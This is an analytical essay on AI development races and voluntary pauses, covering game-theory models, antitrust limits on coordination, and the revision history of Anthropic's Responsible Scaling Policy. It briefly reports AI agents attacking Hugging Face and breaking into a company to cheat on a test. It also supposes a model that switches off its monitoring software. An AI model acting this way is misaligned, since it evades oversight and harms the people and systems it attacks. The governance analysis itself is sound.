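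Suppose *R* is 20, *C* is 10 and *M* is 15. With no penalty, the developer compares 20 with 25 (*C* + *M*) and goes on, even though it believes its own model is dangerous and the danger is twice the cost of delay. A penalty of at least 5 would make it stop. If the rival stops too, *M* falls to zero, and the developer compares 20 with 10 and stops without any penalty.

*M* should include only the harm that the developer would prevent by staying in. The numbers are invented, and real companies do not put a catastrophe and a lost quarter's revenue on a single scale. But the model separates two ways to make a promise believable, which are to raise the penalty and to give the developer good reason to think that its rivals will stop too.

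The developer does not need to be certain that the rival will stop. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability *q*, the harm it expects from the rival is 15 × (1 − *q*). It stops if 20 is at least 10 + 15 × (1 − *q*), so *q* must be at least one third.

### Two games with the same first impression

Now suppose two developers, A and B, each make this calculation about the other. The table gives each company's gain, with A's first. Going on counts as zero, stopping together gains each company 20 − 10 = 10, and a company that stops alone gains 20 − 10 − 15 = −5.

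| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | −5, 0 |
| **A goes on** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by doing what the other does, whether that is stopping or going on, and both prefer stopping together to racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies may still race, because neither wants to stop alone, but neither has any reason to cheat once it is confident that the other will stop.

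The incentives change if a company can gain something by continuing while its rival stops, such as the rival's customers or a decisive lead. Suppose this gain is worth 12.

| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | −5, 12 |
| **A goes on** | 12, −5 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by continuing whatever B does. If B stops, A gets 12 by continuing and 10 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and −5 by stopping. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 0, although both would have got 10 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance does not solve it, because a company that knows its rival has stopped still does better by continuing.

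A penalty can make a promise to stop believable. A penalty of 3 for breaking the promise lowers the value of going on alone to 9, which is less than the 10 from stopping together, so the game becomes an assurance game again. This penalty is too small to make either company stop alone, which takes at least 5, but it can keep both companies in a joint agreement once they have entered it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the leading AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables. The tables differ in whether a company would go on if it knew that the others had stopped, which outsiders cannot observe. The money at stake makes a prize plausible, as Axios reports that about 40 percent of the stock market now depends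 on the AI story.

The companies describe themselves as being in an assurance game. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This may well be true, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, because the company gains if its rival believes the claim and stops.

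The one public attempt to get every laboratory to stop failed, but it is unclear whether distrust between laboratories was the reason. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed but no laboratory paused. He thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, *R* was small, and a company would have kept training whatever it expected its rivals to do.

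### Who estimates the danger from the rival

In both tables, each company believes the other is less careful. They cannot both be right, yet each acts on its belief. Felstead makes the same point about the real companies. If each thinks it is more careful than its competitors, each will conclude that it should keep going.

The developer estimates *M* itself, usually with poor information, because rivals keep their safety work partly secret. The people making the estimate would also lose out if the developer stopped. And if the developer continues, nobody finds out what the rival would have done with the lead, so a mistaken estimate may go uncorrected for years.

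Moral conviction makes this worse. A developer that joined the race because it thought itself more responsible than others has a strategy that already depends on that judgment. If it overrates its own care, it overstates *M* because it exaggerates how much it differs from its rival, and it understates *R* because it trusts its own model too much. Both errors favor continuing, and the developer can make them without lying. Suppose the correct figures are *R* = 20, *C* = 10 and *M* = 10, so that *R* equals *C* + *M* and the developer should only just stop. If it underestimates *R* by a tenth and overestimates *M* by a tenth, it compares 18 with 21 and continues.

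One company's error can also spread. Three equally careful developers would face no harm from one another if all stopped. But if one wrongly decides that the others are reckless and continues, the other two then have a rival that really is going ahead with a dangerous model, and they have a better reason to continue than the first one had.

*M* is not always exaggerated, because some companies do take less care than others. A developer can at least have someone outside the company estimate *M*, and record the estimate before problems arise with a model. It can also ask what evidence would persuade it that its rival is about as careful. If it cannot name any, its figure for *M* is not really an estimate.

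### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so its progress is its skill minus its precaution. The team with the most progress wins, and the chance that its AI causes no disaster equals its level of precaution.

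Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as there is no disaster. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leading team's skill exceeds the second team's by *d*, and both know this. If the leader takes precaution *s*, the second team can overtake only by taking just under *s* − *d*, which gives it about an *s* − *d* chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will hold back as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *d*/*e*, or to 1 (full precaution) if *d*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity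 falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader takes full precaution and there is no chance of disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that enmity and extra teams can both raise the danger, especially if risk-taking affects the outcome of the race more than skill does. More surprisingly, information can raise it too. In a race between two teams with full enmity, each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, the leader's precaution level equals its lead, so a leader with a narrow lead takes almost no precautions. The lead averages one third, which raises the chance of disaster to about 67 percent.

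This bears on proposals for more openness between companies. In the model, information about who is ahead is dangerous. Information about how much precaution a rival takes, which an outside inspector could supply, does not have that effect, because the teams cannot make an agreement that depends on it. Publishing benchmark scores and verifying a pause both increase transparency, but they may have opposite effects.

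The percentages follow from the race model's assumptions and are not forecasts for real companies. Two of those assumptions probably make the race look more dangerous than it is. The model assumes that the race happens once and the winner takes everything, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can respond to what others do. It also assumes that every unit of precaution reduces progress by one unit, although better monitoring may also make a product more useful. A third assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, probably makes the race look safer than it is, because a losing company's system could also escape control.

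In the model, enmity can come from distrust as well as malice. A developer that thinks its rival's success would be a catastrophe, because it distrusts the rival's values or government, will cut the same precautions as one that simply hates losing.

### When discretion beats a rule

A developer might reply that binding itself in advance would be foolish. When a model fails a test, the developer's staff will know what the failure looked like, what safeguards exist and what rivals are doing. The people who wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier, knew none of this. Fischer (1988) explains that economists had trouble answering the same argument about monetary policy until 1977. A policymaker with discretion could always take the action a rule required if it was a good one, so discretion seemed at least as good as any rule.

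The argument depends on how well the decision-maker can tell genuine alarms from false ones when they occur. Suppose the rival will stop too, so that *M* is zero. If an alarm is genuine, stopping avoids a harm of 20 but sacrifices 10, for a net gain of 10. If it is false, stopping loses 10. Suppose also that one alarm in five is false. A developer that always obeys the rule gains 6 per alarm on average. A developer with perfect judgment does better with discretion, because it ignores the false alarms and gains 8.

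But a developer under pressure may persuade itself that some genuine alarms are false. Once it dismisses more than a quarter of them, its average falls below 6 and the rule would have been better. If the harm is 100 instead of 20, the rule is better once the developer dismisses about 3 percent of genuine alarms. If the harm is 20 but half the alarms are false, discretion does at least as well as the rule even if the developer dismisses every genuine alarm.

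A binding rule makes most sense when the possible harm is very large compared with the losses from delay and the test that triggers the rule is fairly reliable. A rule that halts work whenever a model shows some vague sign of improvement would meet neither condition. Defenders of discretion can reasonably cite the six-month pause proposed in 2023, if Amodei is right that researchers could have done little with the time.

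Rivals also cannot rely on a company's discretion, however good its judgment. If a company says it will decide when the time comes, others have no reason to expect it to stop, so they have less reason to stop themselves. In the assurance game, a believable rule may never have to overcome *M*, because the rival's response to the rule removes *M*.

A rule can also require different actions in different circumstances and specify in advance what evidence would end a halt. But nobody can list every circumstance. Few people in 2023, for example, would have written a clause about a group of AI agents breaking into another company to cheat on a test. To allow revision without giving up commitment, Kydland and Prescott suggested that a legislature could set the rules for economic policy and have any change take effect only after two years. A developer that gives 90 days' notice before weakening its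 stop rule applies the same idea on a shorter timescale, though 90 days is a long time in AI.

### Matching and small steps

If most of the obstacle is *M*, developers can reduce it by making commitments that others match. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's, without waiting for anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company gave up much, since neither had promised to stop anything. But the commitments could make a later agreement to stop easier, because evaluators inside both companies could tell each company whether the other had really stopped.

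In December, six companies accepted shared deadlines under a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because the deadlines are shared, no signatory falls behind another by complying. Again, the companies did not promise to halt any work.

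Schelling thought that small steps could build trust where one large promise would fail. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity, each may hold back to see whether the other cheats. If they split the gift into many small payments, each can test the other at little risk. Developers could likewise pause for two weeks, check each other, and then pause for longer. This works only while no single step is decisive. A company that thought a few weeks of recursive self-improvement could give it a permanent lead would not see even a two-week pause as a small risk.

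Amodei's proposal to slow AI development instead of halting it also makes the step smaller. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he argues that moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. A slower pace reduces both *C* and *M*. It also prevents less harm than a full stop, so it works better for dangers that researchers can fix with more time than for a finished model they cannot control.

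### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, gives the full text and a count of 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

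Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

In one tally that thezvi reproduces, signatories make up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are based on LinkedIn headcounts that include non-researchers, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior employees. thezvi notes that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. One well-funded company outside an agreement is enough to keep *M* above zero for everyone else.

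The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies see the problem in similar terms. It is weaker evidence about whether their employers would stop. A costly signal is an action that an uncommitted company would be unwilling to take, and even an uncommitted company could easily endorse a request for future tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a third party to support it.

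Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft, because phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity. thezvi replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people who disagree about the danger sign. That seems right for collecting signatures, but the same ambiguity would be a serious flaw in an agreement to stop, since companies that mean different things by "risk" will also disagree about when to stop.

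### Coordination and competition law

Amodei's plan goes further than the letter. In its second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. American competition law makes this difficult because the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

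Felstead shows that the legal risk of a pausing scheme depends on its design. His example is *Coordinated Pausing* by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. Other developers would then hear of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is higher if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if the companies formally agree to pause.

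Companies make a joint pause believable by promising to stop, notifying each other of failed tests, verifying compliance and punishing defectors. Felstead points out that these same steps would help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed. A pause without them would be legally safer, but rivals would have less reason to trust it.

Even if a court agreed to weigh harms and benefits, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, and triple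 damages if the company loses.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse the companies of proposing, accepting and confirming the agreement in public, and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They use Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as proof that he knew of the legal risk. A public statement that a company is willing to match a rival's pause is close to the minimum that an assurance game requires, and companies may stop making such statements if the suit succeeds. The plaintiffs have so far only made allegations, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

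Antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. He thinks they are asking for barriers against new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and that two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Official guidance from 2014 already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats.

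The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are often talking about different activities. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk. Companies probably don't need one to share a security flaw or a test. But a joint pause would consist of agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which Mondaq notes the 2014 guidance does not necessarily cover. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would view companies that agree to slow down very differently from companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables.

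Some critics object to coordination itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect large companies such as Anthropic from smaller ones that cannot afford to comply with the rules. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, has objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver". Their suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies might save money and keep their positions by agreeing to slow down, and outsiders could not easily tell a safety pause from an ordinary cartel. An agreement would be easier to defend if it applied only to models that had failed a stated test and someone other than the companies decided when the pause began and ended.

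A law that required every frontier developer to stop under the same conditions would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It would also provide the penalty that voluntary promises lack. Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace development because it covers companies that refuse to cooperate. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. In October, AI companies instead asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

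### A walkout by researchers

Under another proposal, individual researchers rather than companies would promise to stop working on making models more capable for a set number of months, if enough of their peers at all the frontier laboratories made the same promise. They might take leave or do only safety research. The condition is meant to keep any researcher from stopping alone, and the fear of stopping alone also keeps companies racing in the assurance game.

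The plan follows the example of synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Those scientists feared they could not control such organisms once they existed. They also had no large business that depended on finishing the work, whereas AI researchers' employers would lose revenue within days of a halt.

A researcher who signed would have little to lose until enough others had signed, but then the temptation to break the promise would return. Someone who stayed at work while colleagues left would keep a salary and might gain a promotion, and their staying would hardly affect the length of the pause. The proposed website would publish only the number of signatories at each company, under a disguised name. This would protect people from retaliation, but the public could not tell who had failed to walk out,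 so breaking the promise would carry almost no penalty. The organisers also have no complete solution for confirming where signatories work without exposing them.

Keeping the promise could be very hard on some researchers. A foreign researcher on a common type of US work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences much worse than unemployment. If researchers at Chinese laboratories, or at any company a few months behind the leaders, did not take part in a long walkout, their employers could take the lead.

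Any researchers who did walk out would be giving up a lot, which would make the walkout a much stronger signal than the July letter. But its direct effect on development may shrink as AI does more of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and a staff strike disrupts a company less if its models can keep working.

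## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). With one narrow exception, it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whether or not its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and kept only a limited duty to delay. It had already weakened the promise in a footnote, which attracted far less attention.

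### The promise of 2023

The policy committed Anthropic to having a certain set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights if the model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for more capable models, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the post announcing the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined these two levels in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what such models could do.

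The promise to pause connected the two halves of each commitment. Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

Anthropic needed early warning to pause in time, so its original policy called for a full round of tests every three months. A model that passed was supposed to be far enough below the dangerous level that a version about six times larger in scale would not reach it.

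Anthropic also promised to update the policy regularly, so changes to the text were to be expected. Anthropic said much less about rivals. Williams and Freund quote a clause that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, when AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not come close to that description.

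### The amendments before 2026

The second version, of October 2024, changed the exception for rivals. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. It would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe, so a competitor that was merely less careful could trigger it.

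Anthropic did not include this large change to the promise in its list of the version's most notable changes. In that list, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic instead described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader who relied on the list would have thought the promise was as firm as before.

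Anthropic loosened the testing rules in the same version. It doubled the interval between full rounds of tests to six months, because the shorter one had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold margin, arguing that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably. In the update notes published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year, and that it had never designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. The missed deadline was trivial, but the missing margin mattered more, because a company that can't tell how close it is to a threshold may cross it before discovering that it should have paused.

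In 2024 Anthropic also changed its rules for models that can survive and copy themselves without human help. Under the first version, a model that reached set levels of this ability automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that those levels did not justify the safeguards, so reaching them would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation. It also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

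In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

Anthropic amended the policy again on 14 May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was again relaxing a requirement just as it came into force.

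Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This version was in force when Anthropic rewrote the policy.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The same day, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. That dispute concerned Anthropic's usage policies, which are separate from the RSP.

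The new version no longer contains the general promise to pause. Anthropic now lists separately what it will do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. The table summarises both lists for the four capabilities that version 3.0 covers.

| Capability | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
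|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security close to RAND's level 4 |
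| Sabotage by models with wide access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research | Pursue security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers theft by states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

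RAND, an American think tank, grades how well a developer protects its weights, and its level 4 is meant to stop thieves with the resources of a state. Williams and Freund note that the earlier policy included this level among Anthropic's own future obligations, as the ASL-4 security standard. It now appears only in the last column.

Williams and Freund describe the overall effect as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with modest requirements and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

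Anthropic also gave up an obligation attached to the lower AI research threshold, AI R&D-4. If a model reached it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case", identifying the main risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how it had dealt with them. Version 3.0 has only a single, much higher threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

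In return, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. In one, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets itself goals for security, safeguards, making models behave as intended, and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will grade its progress in public and try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. One goal was to find ways round its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic, by its own assessment, met this goal in October, nearly three months early.

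Risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all the models Anthropic has released, as well as internal models that add significant risk. In each report the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide.

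Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information important for judging the risk. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy does not let them stop a model.

Williams and Freund think these documents are a real gain because, when they wrote, no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead with a model. But they doubt that a risk report can have the same effect as a pause, which would show that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might push governments to act. A report that called the risk unacceptable and still justified deployment would not provoke the same reaction.

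### The duty to delay that remains

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out two situations in which Anthropic must still delay development and deployment. Both apply only to models that reach the new AI research threshold.

One situation arises when Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay for as long as that takes. But this duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

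In the other situation, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will have one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.

Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one careless competitor is close behind, because it is then neither alone in front nor facing only careful competitors. That is also when people would most want to know what a safety-minded company will do.

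The conditions also favour continuing when the facts are unclear. When Anthropic leads, it has to pause only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It has to pause to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Companies keep much of this information secret, so Anthropic may often have neither kind of evidence. A stricter draft would have required it to pause unless it had clear evidence that a careless competitor was close.

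"Significant lead" is undefined, and a lead shrinks during a delay. Suppose Anthropic is ten months ahead, considers a lead of at least six months significant, and needs a year to make its model safe. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, its duty to delay lapses after about four months, with eight months of safety work left.

Anthropic's duty to pause as the leading developer ends once it thinks its lead is no longer significant, even if the competitor hasn't finished its model or released anything. This exception is wider than the one The Indian Express reported, which was that Anthropic would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

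A third provision in the appendix requires Anthropic to make a serious effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it could do so at similar cost. Anthropic need not delay any model in the meantime. Williams and Freund consider the provision valuable because it encourages developers to compete on safety.

### Later versions and a moving threshold

Anthropic had amended version 3.0 four times by July 2026. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it stated that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix did not cover, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to improve a model's safety. It described this as a clarification. That seems right, because a company can stop work whether or not its policy provides for it, and the new wording does not oblige Anthropic to pause.

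Later that month, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

The changes to the AI research threshold matter most here because the remaining duty to delay depends on it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing more of the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

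Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make that power three times as effective, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a normal year. It grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two normal years, so the pace has doubled if it grows 81-fold in one.

The increase must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much. Suppose other sources of progress slowed, so that a year without AI's help would bring only a threefold increase, but AI kept the increase at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress, since two threefold years also make a ninefold increase. But the threshold would not be crossed, because ninefold is no faster than the old record. Anthropic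 says this is deliberate, because it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define. So models could do much of the research at Anthropic without triggering any duty to delay.

Anthropic has since decided that it has met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November amendment to the company's investor prospectus. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which it did not think had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models in use by mid-July had already crossed the company's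 early warning threshold for automated research.

Zinner notes that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of its research. But the policy's duty to delay covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop", so whether it applies now may depend on how soon the expected models arrive. Even if it does apply, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had a significant lead or if all its close competitors were careful. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months, and a gap that small makes a significant lead hard to claim. When Anthropic put off training its next model that month, Amodei described the delay as voluntary.

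The policy may change again. In early November, Anthropic was considering an update to keep humans in control of frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### A rival two months behind

To see how far the texts differ, suppose the hypothetical developer whose model switches off its monitoring software had adopted Anthropic's policy. Its model has crossed the relevant threshold, the required safeguards are a year away, and a rival with laxer tests will have a similar model in two months.

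Under the 2023 text, the developer must pause. The emergency exception does not apply, because the rival is careless but is not a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Unless the developer rewrites the policy, it must stay paused even after the rival overtakes it.

Under the October 2024 text, the developer can probably continue. A rival two months away is plausibly about to pass the threshold, and its safeguards are not equivalent, so the developer may lower its own requirements. It must also press the US government to act. If it does not use this exception, it must pause.

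Under the 2026 text, the developer has no duty to pause, because it has no clear evidence that it is alone and it knows that its rival is not careful. It must still explain in a risk report why it went ahead. If the rival's behaviour is a major part of the explanation, the developer's board and trustees must approve the report.

| Text | Starting point | Effect of the careless rival | What the developer must do |
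|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause | None, short of an extreme emergency | Pause for the year it needs |
| October 2024 | Pause | Lets the developer lower its safeguards | Pause, or use the exception and lobby the government |
| February 2026 | Continue, unless a condition for delay is met | Prevents either condition from being met | Report its reasons and, if they rest on the rival, get the board's and trustees' approval |

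If the rival were careful instead, the 2026 text would require the developer to delay until its own protections were as good as the rival's. If the rival were two years behind, the developer would be the leader and would have to delay, at least while its lead remained significant. So the promise still requires a delay in some cases, but not when a competitor is both close and careless, which is the situation developers usually say they worry about.

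All this assumes a highly capable model. Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections for a less capable model that could still help someone make a biological weapon. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it found it could not keep those protections in place.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. If others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

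As the earlier calculation of rival risks showed, this is true only if the developer's presence makes its rivals less dangerous or keeps their models from appearing. Anthropic offers no estimate of that effect in version 3.0, and it concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It had also already added an exception for such a situation in October 2024. The danger of pausing alone is therefore a good reason for an exception, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the rule as well.

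Williams and Freund offer a better explanation. They think Anthropic had three options when it could not meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, claim the exception, or drop the promise and say why. Claiming the exception would give it an incentive to argue that its model added little to the existing risk even when it added a lot. They prefer the third option. However, version 3.0 also lets Anthropic justify a model by comparing it with rivals' models, so the incentive remains. The company must now set out the comparison in a report and have its board and trustees approve it, which is an improvement.

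Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has also argued in a post that the old policy's thresholds created bad incentives. When crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed it. Anthropic did announce in November that it had met the new research threshold, but doing so required much less of the company than a pause would have. That fits Karnofsky's argument, though it also means that the declaration itself stopped very little.

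Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

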